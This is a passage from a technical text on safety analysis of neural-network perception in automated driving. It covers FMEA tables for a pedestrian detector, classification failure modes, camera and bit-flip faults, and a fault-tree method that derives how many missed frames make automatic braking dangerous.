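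These tables also show that the guidewords alone reveal little about why a network fails. "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" appears as a possible cause of all 26 deviations. It is the only listed cause that refers to the learned component, and it would be true of any network that misread an image. The other causes include a faulty camera, out-of-range values and obscured markings. In their discussion, Molloy and McDermid suggest that requirements could cover the choice of training data or the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), and that training on images of less regular, less rectangular surroundings could make networks less prone to geometric illusions. But an engineer could not derive either remedy from a row of the table.

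None of the 26 deviations in the main worked example uses the guidewords "early" or "late", even though "late" is the one that the Tempe crash best illustrates. The 20 deviations in the companion tables for radar-based cruise control also omit both.

The appendix table on automatic emergency braking also swaps two effects. It lists braking too early when the radar overstates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and braking too late when the radar understates it. The cruise-control table has these the right way round. A reviewer can spot the error in a minute, which is one reason to write such tables down. The error also shows that guidewords only prompt engineers to ask what a failure would do, and that the engineers still have to work out the answer correctly.

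Molloy and McDermid expect some readers to object that competent designers would catch such obvious problems anyway. They reply that cars already on the road malfunction in these ways. They also acknowledge the risk of a combinatorial explosion. Effects change with the operating mode, so a complete table would need another column. For example, an understated speed has different effects when the car is pulling away than when it is holding a steady speed.

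One proposed answer to the problem of scale comes from civil aviation, where manufacturers keep standard lists of hazards and extend them for new designs. The Airbus A380's steerable landing gear, for example, adds the hazard of landing with the wheels pointing the wrong way, which gear with free-turning wheels did not have. Carmakers could share a list for lane centring in the same way. This seems realistic because a table about outputs does not depend on whose network produces them.

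### Which confusions matter

"Other than" is a broad guideword. It covers both mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist and mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow, although the consequences differ greatly. Rick Salay's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada developed CFMEA, an FMEA specifically for classification. The survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes it as a way to identify the failure modes of perception models and their levels of risk. In the lecture slides *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki explains the main ideas and plans similar methods for object detection and for networks that output numbers.

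CFMEA starts from a tree of classes. In the simplest example, "any" divides into background and foreground, and foreground divides into pedestrian and cyclist. A network that cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist may output "foreground", which is correct but imprecise. Czarnecki calls this under-classification. He prefers such broad classes to a list of probabilities because they give the analyst fewer cases to handle.

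With three true classes (pedestrian, cyclist, background) and five possible answers, there are 15 combinations. Three are exactly right, five are vague and seven are wrong. The analyst rates each one by its effect on the car's driving policy, in terms of added risk and lost progress. If the network mistakes a mannequin for a pedestrian, the car mostly loses time. If it mistakes a pedestrian for background, the car may hit someone. Answering "foreground" for a pedestrian or cyclist has almost no effect if the car gives both the same amount of room, and more effect if it treats them differently.

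This ranking is more useful than a plain error rate, but it depends on having the right classes. Cows are background in this tree, so a network that labels a cow as background is counted as correct, even though the car must not hit it. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, found that few people had tried to define consistent requirements for classes, even though many driving benchmarks include a classification task. They propose a structured method for deriving the classes. Without one, a team may fill in the "misclassified" row using whatever categories came with its dataset.

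### The seven standard modes, and an eighth

The carmakers' 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook lists seven ways a function can fail: it can be absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding or delayed. In *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI*, Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024) find that which of these make sense for the output of an AI component depends on whether that output is a category or a number.

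Campean and colleagues analyse a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs. Drivers have complained that such systems brake harshly after reading a limit that is too low, or miss a sign and carry on too fast. The sign reader has to output a speed limit, chosen from a fixed set of categories, and the distance in metres to where it begins. The distance can exceed its true value, but reading 80 where the sign shows 50 counts as a wrong category rather than an excessive value, so Campean and colleagues classify it as "partial function". The two outputs can also fail separately, since the car may have the right limit but the wrong distance.

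They add "early function" to the list. Under the old seven failure modes, one team might call a correct value that arrives too soon "unintended" and another "intermittent". They also warn against deciding whether a delay is serious while naming the failure mode, because that mixes the mode with its effect. The specification should grade delays beforehand.

The main advantage is that the same vocabulary covers the camera, the network and the brakes, so one FMEA can follow a failure through all of them. But some of the words fit badly. For example, "partial" does not describe a reading of 80 in place of 50. There is less reason to leave out "degraded" for categories, because although a single reading cannot degrade, the share of correct readings can fall over several years as the surroundings change. Czarnecki gives new car shapes and unfamiliar pedestrian poses as examples. It would be better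 to keep the word and apply it to the error rate.

Neither the York paper nor the 2024 paper tests whether a team using the new list finds more failure modes than a team without it. Campean and colleagues call their case study a preliminary validation, and Molloy and McDermid were only beginning to try their method on a small delivery robot. Both papers predate ISO/PAS 8800.

### A table for the pedestrian detector

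The schemes combine well. The table below lists seven failure modes for the camera network, with the York guideword where one exists. It separates pre-release tests on labelled images from checks in the moving car.

| Failure mode | Guideword | Effect on the car | Test before release | Check while driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: a person is present and the network reports nobody | No | Brakes late or not at all | Count labelled people without a matching report | Radar or lidar finds an object there |
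| Invented: the network reports a person who is not there | As well as | Brakes for nothing, and the car behind may hit it | Count reports without a matching label | Other sensors find an empty road |
| Misclassified: it reports the person as a post or a cyclist | Other than | Predicts the wrong movement | Tabulate true classes against reported ones | Speed does not fit the class |
| Misplaced: right person, wrong distance or direction | More, less, reverse | Brakes too late or too hard | Compare with surveyed positions | Compare with radar, and reject impossible values |
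| Late: the first report comes too near the person | Late | Has too little room to stop | Measure the delay from first visibility | Log objects that first appear at close range |
| Unstable over time: the person vanishes and returns, or changes class | Intermittent | Loses the person's path, brakes in jerks | Count gaps and class changes per person | Count gaps in each track |
| Wrongly confident: the stated certainty does not match the real one | None | Trusts a wrong report or discards a right one | Compare confidence with the share of correct reports | Flag unfamiliar images |

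Testing for the failure mode "late" requires a specific time limit. At 50 km/h a car covers 7 metres in half a second, so a delay that hardly matters when a person is 60 metres away may determine whether the car hits someone 20 metres away. Both "late" and "unstable" describe behaviour over a sequence of images, so a test set of single photographs cannot reveal them.

The confidence row has no York guideword, although Molloy and McDermid warn that the confidence values of learned models are often statistically unsound. It fits easily into the scheme of Campean and colleagues, because confidence is a number and can exceed its proper value. Suppose the network attaches a confidence of about 0.9 to 1,000 reports and 700 of them are correct. The network is then overconfident by 20 percentage points. This cannot be detected from a single report, since a report at 0.9 should be wrong one time in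 ten anyway. The row therefore describes a property of the network over many images, whereas "missed" describes one event, so a team should not score the two on the same occurrence scale.

The last column depends heavily on other sensors. If radar and camera disagree about whether somebody is ahead, the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. If the car brakes at every disagreement, it misses fewer pedestrians but has more false alarms, which moves part of the risk from the first row to the second.

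### One row, thousands of scenes

A team can review seven rows in an afternoon. An engineer can check each row against a label, and the list stays valid after retraining because only the rates change. These are considerable advantages over listing possible faults inside the network.

The rows, however, list symptoms. "Missed" covers the person with the umbrella at dusk, the child behind a parked car and the man lying in the road. These cases may share only the empty output, and each could need different training images or a different sensor. The row's severity score has to fit the worst of them, so it is a 10, which doesn't help the team decide where to begin. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023), written by engineers at Bosch, starts instead from "safety concerns" that arise from the nature of deep networks. Such a list points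 more directly to causes, but the team then has to work out which wrong outputs each concern would lead to.

A defender of the output table can answer that nobody has to leave the rows so broad. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, show how to divide them. They separate errors by consequence first. Failing to detect a vehicle within 20 metres may be hazardous, whereas the same error far away may be benign, so only the near one counts against safety. They then divide each dangerous error by conditions that affect perception but not the car's own motion, such as rain, lighting or the colour of an object. The total rate is the sum over these conditions:

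P(miss) = Σ P(miss | condition) × P(condition)

The same calculation gave different miss rates for two cars with the same network, depending on how often each drove on wet nights. A team can take the weights for each condition from existing data, such as the frequency of rain from weather bureaus and the mix of vehicle colours from sales figures. If the car moves to a wetter country, the team changes these weights and reuses the conditional miss rates. After retraining the network, it updates the conditional rates and keeps the weights.

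The price is data, because each condition needs its own test set and its own upper limit on the error rate. Salay and colleagues add a margin for sampling error to the measured rate m from N test images:

margin = 2.58 × √(m(1 − m)/N), for 99% confidence

Suppose a network misses 2% of a team's 72,000 labelled pedestrians. The margin of error is 0.13 percentage points, so the team can claim a miss rate of at most 2.13%. The team then splits this failure mode into separate rows for five kinds of weather, three of lighting, four degrees of obstruction, four distances and three types of clothing. That makes 720 rows, with 100 pedestrians in each if they are spread evenly. At the same measured miss rate, the margin for each row grows to 3.6 points and the upper limit rises to 5.6%. To keep the limit below 2.5% in every row, the team would need about 5,200 pedestrians per row, or about 3.7 million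 in total, including many who are partly hidden in a snowstorm at night.

The formula also gives too small a margin when errors are rare. If the network detects all 100 people, the margin is zero, as though the network were perfect. Yet a network with a true miss rate of 4.5% would have a 1% chance of detecting all 100.

In practice, a team could start with the broad row, see where the misses cluster, and split only along those conditions rather than build the full grid. This saves a lot of labelling, but it finds only conditions that somebody thought to record. Salay and colleagues put everything else into a "nominal" case. Suppose one in 1,000 nominal pedestrians carries an umbrella at dusk, and the network misses half of these people and 1% of everyone else. Among 20,000 nominal pedestrians there are about 210 misses, of which ten involve umbrellas. Someone looking through the images might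 notice the pattern, but it would not be visible in the overall miss rate.

For this reason, Salay and colleagues recommend choosing the conditions with CV-HAZOP, a catalogue method that applies guidewords to the whole process of computer vision, including the light, the objects and the lens. The York guidewords describe what the network got wrong. Using CV-HAZOP to identify what could have interfered with the network helps fill in the triggering conditions that the output table leaves out. A team needs both methods, though CV-HAZOP takes much more work.

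### Correct outputs that still cause harm

Splitting rows does not help with a hazard that involves no wrong output. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a lane-keeping network on a road where traces of removed lane markings remain. The training data included no such traces. The network finds the old line and measures the distance to it accurately, so the car steers into the neighbouring lane.

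This is the "expected and accurate" case, one of four ways in which a learned component can contribute to a hazard. The other three are expected outputs with an error, unexpected outputs with an error, and unexpected outputs without one. In an aircraft example of "unexpected and accurate", a collision-avoidance system may have learned that banking left earns the highest reward, although the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right when they meet head-on.

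Whether the lane-keeping network was wrong to report a removed marking as a lane boundary depends on what the labels mean. If they mean "painted line", the output is accurate and the mistake lies in the requirement. If they mean "current edge of the lane", the output is a misplaced boundary and belongs in the table. An analyst who relies on test results will see only the errors that the labels define. Smith and colleagues therefore want their categories used alongside an FMEA, not in place of it. For the pedestrian detector, this means asking, for each row, whether the car could still cause harm even if the network's output matched the label.

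### Faults in the camera

Some causes of a missed pedestrian are broken parts, and these are much easier to study. Campean and colleagues follow the handbook's rule that a wrong input is a failure of the previous function in the chain, so a cracked lens belongs in the camera's rows of the FMEA table, not the network's.

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, carried out an FMEA of this kind. They divided a camera into lens, body, colour filter, image sensor and image processor, and listed 26 failures, including dead pixels and ice. For each failure, they identified where it occurs, its cause and its effect on the image, which is either altered or missing. They found existing remedies for almost every individual failure, but no coordinated approach to the whole set.

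The researchers lacked the reference data to give the failures credible risk ratings, so they measured the effects instead. They wrote software that simulates the failures on real street images from Karlsruhe, taken from the public KITTI benchmark, and ran six object detectors on the results. The 130 settings included 25 strengths of blur, ten levels of brightness and 36 patterns of dirt. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that are reported. Some failures were dangerous and others almost negligible, with common trends across the six detectors.

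Camera failures are easier to test than those in the network's own rows, because an engineer can put ice on the lens and see what happens but cannot inject "insufficient experience of umbrellas" into a finished network. However, Ceccarelli and Secci scored the detection of cars, not pedestrians, and left out failures that produce no picture at all. The number of settings also reflects how many images of dirt or scratches were available, not how often lenses get dirty, so an average over all 130 settings would not estimate risk.

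The detectors they tested are now outdated, and the size of the drops may not carry over to current networks. The list of failures and the procedure are less dated. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a later master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, examines end-to-end systems, in which one trained system turns sensor data into a planned path. It found that different architectures fail differently when perception degrades. ST-P3, for example, produces noisy hallucinations, which would count as "invented" in the table. The same camera fault can therefore cause different failure modes in different networks, so a company that changes its network has to repeat the injection tests.

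A broken camera is also harder to distinguish from a difficult scene than the handbook's rule suggests. Ceccarelli and Secci's list includes rain on the lens and flare from a low sun, although nothing in the camera has failed in either case. Under ISO 21448, both would be triggering conditions. The classification affects which team acts on them, since the camera team can add a heater or a wiper and the network team can add rainy images to the training set.

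### Bit flips in the chip

A pedestrian can also go unreported because of a random hardware fault in the chip that runs the network. A stray particle may flip a bit in memory, or a circuit may wear out. Chip makers can estimate the rates of these faults from measurements, so the classical calculations work for them.

The damage from a bit flip depends on which bit it hits and how long the error lasts. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the common 32-bit number format, flipping the last bit changes it by 0.00000006, and no detection is likely to change. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns the weight into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which can dominate every later calculation that uses it. Eight-bit whole numbers limit the damage, since the worst flip moves a weight by half of its range. A flip in a stored weight affects every image until the system reloads the network, while one in an intermediate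 result usually spoils a single image.

ISO 26262 sorts the faults of safety-related hardware by their consequences. As Campean and colleagues list them, they may be safe, they may be multiple-point faults (harmful only in combination with another fault) that are detected, perceived by the driver or latent, or they may be single-point or residual faults, which can violate a safety goal on their own. A standard measure is the share of the total fault rate that does not belong to this last group:

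single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of single-point and residual faults / rate of all faults)

Suppose the memory has 400 faults per billion hours, half of them don't affect any detection that matters, and error-correcting memory handles 99% of the rest (all figures are invented). The residual rate is 400 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2 per billion hours, so the single-point fault metric is 1 − 2/400 = 99.5%, above the ISO 26262 target of 99% for the highest integrity level. Without error correction, the metric would be 50%.

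The only figure here that depends on the network is the share of faults, one half, that change nothing important. Engineers can estimate this share by fault injection, which means flipping bits while the network runs and comparing its detections with those from a fault-free run. They have to repeat the test for each network and number format, but they do not need to understand what the weights mean.

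The pedestrian table lists both the bit flip and the missing umbrella images as causes of "missed", but it gives a rate per hour only for the bit flip, which is likely to be by far the smaller cause. A car that meets ten pedestrians an hour and misses 1% of them has one miss every ten hours. If only one in 10,000 of those misses were dangerous, there would still be 10,000 dangerous misses per billion hours, compared with two from memory bit flips.

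## A fault tree of error sequences: automatic braking

An FMEA row for missed pedestrians does not distinguish a miss that lasts a tenth of a second, which usually has no effect, from one that lasts until the collision, which can kill someone. A team therefore needs to know how long a miss must last before it becomes dangerous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima determine this with a fault tree whose events are error sequences, patterns of wrong outputs over time, such as an obstacle missed for two seconds in total. They call their model of these errors STEAM and the method for building the tree MoSAFE.

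The example is a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. The stopping distances would be the same if the camera network had to detect a person standing in the road, but the injuries would be worse.

### Why one missed frame seldom matters

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 50 m from where it should stop. It needs to brake at v²/(2x) = 10²/(2 × 50) = 1 m/s². If the detector misses the vehicle ahead for a tenth of a second, the car may speed up slightly instead of braking. It then reaches 10.1 m/s, covers about 1 m, and has to brake at 10.1²/(2 × 49) = 1.04 m/s², a difference no passenger would notice.

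But each further missed frame increases the braking required, until it exceeds what the brakes can deliver. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore define a hazardous behaviour pattern by how far, and for how long, the car must deviate from its intended behaviour to create a hazard in a given scenario. They define a hazardous error pattern in the same way for the output of one component, such as the detector.

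Each pattern covers many sequences of hits and misses. For example, "braking interrupted in at least 19 of 150 steps" includes both a single long gap and 19 separate steps spread over the approach. This grouping is coarse, but 150 frames allow 2¹⁵⁰ sequences, about 10⁴⁵, which is too many to analyse one at a time.

The analysis has two stages, which match two clauses of ISO 21448. In the first, the analysts look only at the car's behaviour and at conditions that affect whether a lack of braking does harm, such as an obstacle in the lane or a slippery road. In the second, they add the car's components and the conditions that affect its sensors, such as fog or the obstacle's colour. A team that replaces its detector can keep the results of the first stage.

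### How long can the brakes fail to act?

In the example, the car approaches at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and should stop 5 m behind a stationary vehicle. At a comfortable deceleration of 1 m/s², the car needs 15²/(2 × 1) = 112.5 m to stop, so the vehicle is placed 117.5 m ahead. An undisturbed stop takes 15 seconds, or 150 steps of 0.1 s.

A simple driving policy controls the car. At each moment, it calculates the braking needed to stop at the right place from the speed v and the distance d to the vehicle:

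required braking = v² / (2(d − 5))

If the result is between 1 and 8 m/s², the car brakes at that rate. If it is higher, the car brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s². The model's worst-case assumption is that, during an interruption, the car accelerates at 1 m/s² until it is back at 15 m/s.

In one run, the analysts interrupt the braking twice, for 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. After the first interruption, the car has to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1. After the second, even full braking is too weak, and the car hits the vehicle at 6 m/s. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to the same impact speed. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, stated without proof, that a single interruption can always replace several and cause a harder impact. They therefore only need to find the shortest single interruption that leads to contact.

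That turns out to be 1.97 seconds, which a reader can check by hand. Let the interruption begin at speed v and last for τ seconds. The car has been braking at 1 m/s², so at that moment it is v²/2 + 5 metres from the vehicle. During the interruption it covers vτ + τ²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + τ. It then needs another (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop at 8 m/s². It just touches the vehicle if

vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16 = v²/2 + 5

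The smallest τ that solves this is √(35/9) ≈ 1.97 seconds, at v ≈ 2.5 m/s. A gap is therefore most dangerous near the end of the approach, when the car is moving at 9 km/h about 8 m from the vehicle. A gap of the same length at the start would raise the required braking to only about 1.4 m/s².

The 1.97 seconds contain 19 complete steps of 0.1 s. If fewer than 19 of the 150 steps are interrupted, braking is absent for at most 1.8 seconds and the car cannot hit the vehicle, however the interrupted steps are distributed. Under the paper's rounding, a collision becomes possible at 19 or more interrupted steps, but it is far from certain. The rounding is slightly conservative, because 19 steps last 1.9 seconds, which is also just short of contact.

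Longer interruptions allow harder impacts. The table uses the severity classes of ISO 26262, which run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).

| Worst possible outcome | Impact speed | Total interruption |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | None | Less than 1.97 s |
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s |
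| S3 | 10.3 to 15 m/s | 3.57 to 7.83 s |

The last figure, 7.83 seconds, is the time the car takes to reach the vehicle if it never brakes at all.

The boundary between S2 and S3 appears to be a mistake. If a 3.5-second interruption begins at 7.3 m/s, when the vehicle is 31.6 m away, the car speeds up to about 10.8 m/s before hitting it, which is already S3. The calculation that reproduces the other boundaries gives 3.37 seconds for this one. The error doesn't affect the limit of 19 steps, but a team that used the table to set a separate limit for fatal crashes would set it too high.

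The classes describe injuries to belted people in the front seats of the braking car. They are cautious for these occupants because they are based on the full impact speed as the change in the car's speed. When two cars of equal mass collide, the real change is about half that. The classes don't apply to pedestrians, whom a car could seriously injure at speeds that leave its own occupants unhurt.

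### Down the tree to the detector

The next step is to find which errors inside the system would interrupt the braking for that long. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use weakest preconditions, an idea from the 1970s for proving that programs are correct. The weakest precondition of a result is the broadest condition on the inputs that still guarantees the result. Programmers normally apply it to a result they want, but here the analysts apply it to a dangerous output and look for every pattern of input errors that would make a component produce it. They start at the braking command and work back one component at a time.

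The first component in the fault tree is the driving policy, which gets its information about the vehicle ahead from a tracker, software that follows objects from frame to frame. If the tracker reports no vehicle, the policy treats the road as clear and the car doesn't brake. In this simplified model, the car fails to brake in exactly the steps in which the tracker loses the vehicle.

The tracker in turn depends on the detector, a neural network. To avoid reacting to brief misses, the tracker keeps reporting a vehicle until the detector has missed it for a set number of frames in a row. The exact precondition is therefore hard to write down, because the effect of a miss depends on the frames before it. The analysts replace the precondition with the larger, simpler set of all sequences with at least 19 missed frames. This is safe because the tracker can compensate for the detector's misses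 but never adds any, so every sequence that interrupts braking for 19 steps must contain at least 19 misses.

| Place in the system | Event | Relation to the event above |
|---|---|---|
| Braking command | No braking in at least 19 of 150 steps | Top event |
| Tracker | No vehicle reported in at least 19 of 150 steps | Exact: both events happen or neither does |
| Detector | Any sequence of misses that gets through the tracker for that long | Exact, but hard to write down |
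| Detector, simplified | At least 19 misses in 150 frames | Includes every sequence in the row above, and some harmless ones |

Czarnecki and Kuwajima draw the last link as a logical implication, with a different arrow from the causal links, so a reader can see where they have deliberately overstated the danger. The result is a bound:

P(braking interrupted in 19 or more steps) ≤ P(detector misses 19 or more of 150 frames)

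If the detector's supplier keeps the right-hand side below a limit, the left-hand side stays below it too. The supplier can test the right-hand side without the rest of the car.

The simplification can lead a team to reject a good system. For example, a tracker may be able to bridge nine missed frames while the detector misses every second frame. The tracker never loses the vehicle and the car brakes normally, but the detector has 75 misses in 150 frames, far over the limit. The team would then need a more precise pattern, for instance one that counts only misses in long runs.

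So far the tree is a chain, because only one input is wrong at a time. A second example adds branches. The car may also brake too weakly if it underestimates its own speed. This is much less dangerous than not braking, since the policy recalculates at every step and makes up for the shortfall. The car overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm if it brakes 14% too weakly throughout, and by less than 2 m, well within the 5 m gap, if it brakes at half the required strength. Required braking is proportional to the square of the speed, so braking at half strength corresponds to underestimating the speed by 29%.

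The top event, hazardous braking, then has three branches: too many misses with an acceptable speed estimate, a bad speed estimate with few misses, or both. If the two errors are independent and rare, the third branch is negligible and

P(hazardous braking) ≈ P(too many misses) + P(speed estimate too low)

This is ordinary fault tree arithmetic, except that the analysts must recalculate the limit on misses for a car that already brakes as weakly as the "acceptable" speed error allows.

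### The simulation check

The calculation's accuracy depends on how well it models the car. To test it, the researchers used WISE-ADS, a working automated driving system from the University of Waterloo, in a detailed simulator. Its detector is a neural network that processes lidar data, and earlier track tests had shown that the simulated braking closely resembles that of the real car, a 2015 Lincoln. They adjusted the model to this system's braking, acceleration and reaction times. The model then predicted that up to seven missed frames would be safe, or 16 if the tracker had already found the vehicle and could keep track of it through nine of them.

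They then deleted the vehicle from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, starting at the worst moment according to the model, and ran each setting 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed in every run with 27. The model erred on the safe side by seven frames, mainly because the real system accelerated less during an interruption than assumed in the model.

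The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that a search with random error sequences would have needed orders of magnitude more runs. Such a search uses the actual software and doesn't require building a model, but it can't rule out a dangerous sequence that nobody tried.

The researchers then propose to limit the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames, the length of an undisturbed stop in this system. This limit is less strict than the calculated limit of 16 and has weaker support. A hundred runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. All the runs also used one unbroken gap at a moment selected using the model, so they cannot be used to check whether the model is wrong about which gaps are worst. A cautious team would keep the calculated limit and treat the seven extra frames as a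 margin.

### The same accuracy, very different risks

Developers usually report accuracy per frame. The following illustration is invented and does not come from Czarnecki and Kuwajima. A detector misses the stationary vehicle in 5% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others. Over 150 frames it misses 7.5 on average, and the chance of reaching the dangerous pattern is

P(19 or more misses) = Σ C(150, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0002, summed from k = 19 to 150

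That is about 2 approaches in 10,000. But real misses cluster, because successive frames show the same object in the same light. In the table, the miss rate stays at 5% and only the distribution of the misses changes.

| Distribution of the misses | Approaches with 19 or more, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Every frame independent | 2 |
| 1 vehicle in 100 missed in every frame, the others independently in about 4% of frames | 100 |
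| 1 vehicle in 20 missed in every frame, the others never | 500 |
| Misses in blocks of one second, with each block independent | 1,710 |

All four detectors are correct in 95% of frames, the figure the stop-sign detector had to meet, yet the last reaches the pattern almost 900 times as often as the first. The detector that reaches the pattern most often is not the most dangerous, however. Two separate one-second gaps are nearly always harmless because the car recovers in between, but a vehicle that the detector misses in every frame leads to a collision at full speed unless another sensor or the driver intervenes.

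A detector with higher accuracy can even be worse. One that misses 1 vehicle in 100 in every frame and makes no other mistakes is correct in 99% of frames, but it reaches the dangerous pattern about fifty times as often as the 95% accurate detector with independent errors.

Salay and colleagues applied a forerunner of the method to a real network, a lidar detector in a car approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h. The approaching car had weaker brakes and accelerated harder than the one in the 2023 example, so an interruption of only 0.48 seconds, a quarter as long, could cause a crash. That is five frames at ten frames per second. The tracker bridged another nine missed frames, so the dangerous pattern was 14 misses in the 55 frames of the approach.

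On street images from Karlsruhe, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary scenes and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. Assuming that frames are independent, the adjusted rates give upper bounds of about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary approaches and 1 in 490 for crowded ones. Weighting these bounds by how often each kind of scene occurs gives an overall bound of about 1 in 10,000.

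Although the measured miss rate was lower in crowded scenes, they account for nearly nine tenths of that bound because the small sample of 67 images made the margin large. More test images of crowded streets would have improved the figure more than a better network would.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses are not independent across frames for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in all later frames. If 1 stopped car in 1,000 is that unusual, these cars alone add a risk ten times as large as the whole calculated bound. They suggest separate formulas for typical and unusual cars, but somebody would have to decide in advance which cars are unusual.

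Even without that correction, the bound is too loose to show that the car is safe. The researchers assume an intersection every 500 m, each with a stopped car. At 40 km/h the car passes 80 intersections an hour, so the bound allows one crash in about 125 hours. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes a common target of 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one crash in about 1.5 million hours, from US accident statistics. The true crash rate would be much lower than the bound, because few intersections have a stopped car in the lane and many sequences of 14 misses are harmless. But each cautious assumption raises the bound the team can prove further above the target.

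### What the method costs

To avoid the independence assumption, a team has to test on whole approaches instead of single images. To show with 95% confidence that the dangerous pattern occurs in at most 1 in 10,000 approaches, it would need about 30,000 recorded approaches in which the pattern never occurs. At 15 seconds each, that is 125 hours of approaches to stationary vehicles, and the team needs enough of them in each kind of weather and light. It can replay the recordings after retraining the network, which makes the expense easier to justify, but it would need new recordings if developers have tuned the network on the old ones.

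The modelling also takes work, because each combination of scenario and hazard needs its own model, with its own worst moment and limit. Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled six scenarios, including a slower vehicle that merges in front, a vehicle ahead that brakes hard, and a junction where the car must give way. In some of these, a different error pattern was more useful, such as consecutive errors at the start of the scenario. They left sideways movements, such as swerving, for later. They report a simulation check only for the interrupted braking, so the only evidence for the other models is that they could be built.

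The driving policy in these models is much simpler than a real one. It switches abruptly between acceleration and braking, reacts without delay in the basic version, and handles only one obstacle. The simulation suggests that this is good enough for braking in a straight line once the analysts add reaction times. With a more elaborate policy or tracker, the weakest precondition may be too complicated to derive, and the team would have to simulate that component instead.

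A bigger restriction is that the method needs signals that people can interpret. When a detector sends "no vehicle reported" to a tracker, the meaning is clear. In a system made mostly of neural networks, the parts exchange long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning, so an analyst cannot tell which of them amount to a missed vehicle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima state that their reasoning from component to component does not apply to such systems. The first stage still applies, because a two-second interruption in braking is equally dangerous whatever software caused it.

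The worked trees also cover only missed objects and wrong speeds. A car that brakes hard for a vehicle that isn't there may cause the driver behind to hit it, and the paper lists this hazard without analysing it. The omission matters because a supplier can meet a limit on misses by making the detector report more doubtful objects. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for the same gap, since it derived a limit for false negatives alone. Their own method sums the risk over both kinds of error:

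risk = Σ P(error) × P(dangerous scene | error) × P(no one can avoid the harm | scene) × P(harm of a given severity)

This gives one budget for false negatives and false positives together, which the braking tree lacks, but it is less specific about time. A limit on false negatives per hour is meaningful only if the team also decides how long an object must go unreported before it counts as a false negative, and the braking calculation gives that duration.

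### Later work on error sequences

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) have since tested perception errors on a larger scale in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing a junction without traffic lights. In 9,661 of them, they inserted errors between perception and control, close to where the Waterloo researchers inserted theirs. Missed vehicles, blind regions, phantom vehicles, delays and direction errors all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Positions that drifted in a straight line reduced the distance to other vehicles but did not significantly raise those odds.

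The simulations measure average effects at one junction, so they don't provide a threshold like the 19 steps. But the longer list of harmful errors suggests how many more patterns a complete tree would need.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use the stopped-car scenario of Salay and colleagues for a camera-based detector. A weakness of the original was that engineers had to choose the conditions for grouping the test images. Salvi and colleagues' software learns the groups from the detector's mistakes and describes each by a typical example, such as clear weather, a city street, daytime and a certain image contrast. While the car drives, the software also warns when conditions resemble a group in which the detector is unreliable.

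This could help a team find conditions in which misses cluster. But the software only calculates the share of individual images with a mistake, so the team still has to work out how often those mistakes occur in a row.

### No causes below the detector

The tree ends at the detector's misses. An analyst can trace an error through the policy and the tracker because people wrote their rules, but nobody can derive which images would make a neural network miss a vehicle 19 times, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on testing for this part. The team groups the possible scenes by type of vehicle, road and weather, measures how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each group, and adds up the weighted rates, as Salay and colleagues do. Each weight must be the frequency of a whole combination of conditions, because conditions such as rain and poor light often occur together. If the total is too high,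 the team can improve the detector, have the car keep larger safety margins, or bar the car from operating in the worst conditions.

ISO 21448 also requires companies to identify the triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that this may be neither feasible nor necessary. A detector may miss a vehicle because of background features or image noise that no one can describe in words. To prove the cause, an engineer would need a second image that differs only in the suspected trigger, and often can't make one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima consider the rate in each group of scenes sufficient for a statistical argument that the car is safe enough.

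The argument is convincing for a team that wants to show it has met its limit, but a team that has missed its limit needs to know what to change. It can't tell from a high rate of long misses in fog whether to collect more foggy images, change the training or fit another sensor. The researchers concede that knowing the causes would help to correct the weakness and strengthen the safety argument.

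## Putting insufficiencies and probabilities into the tree: two industrial proposals

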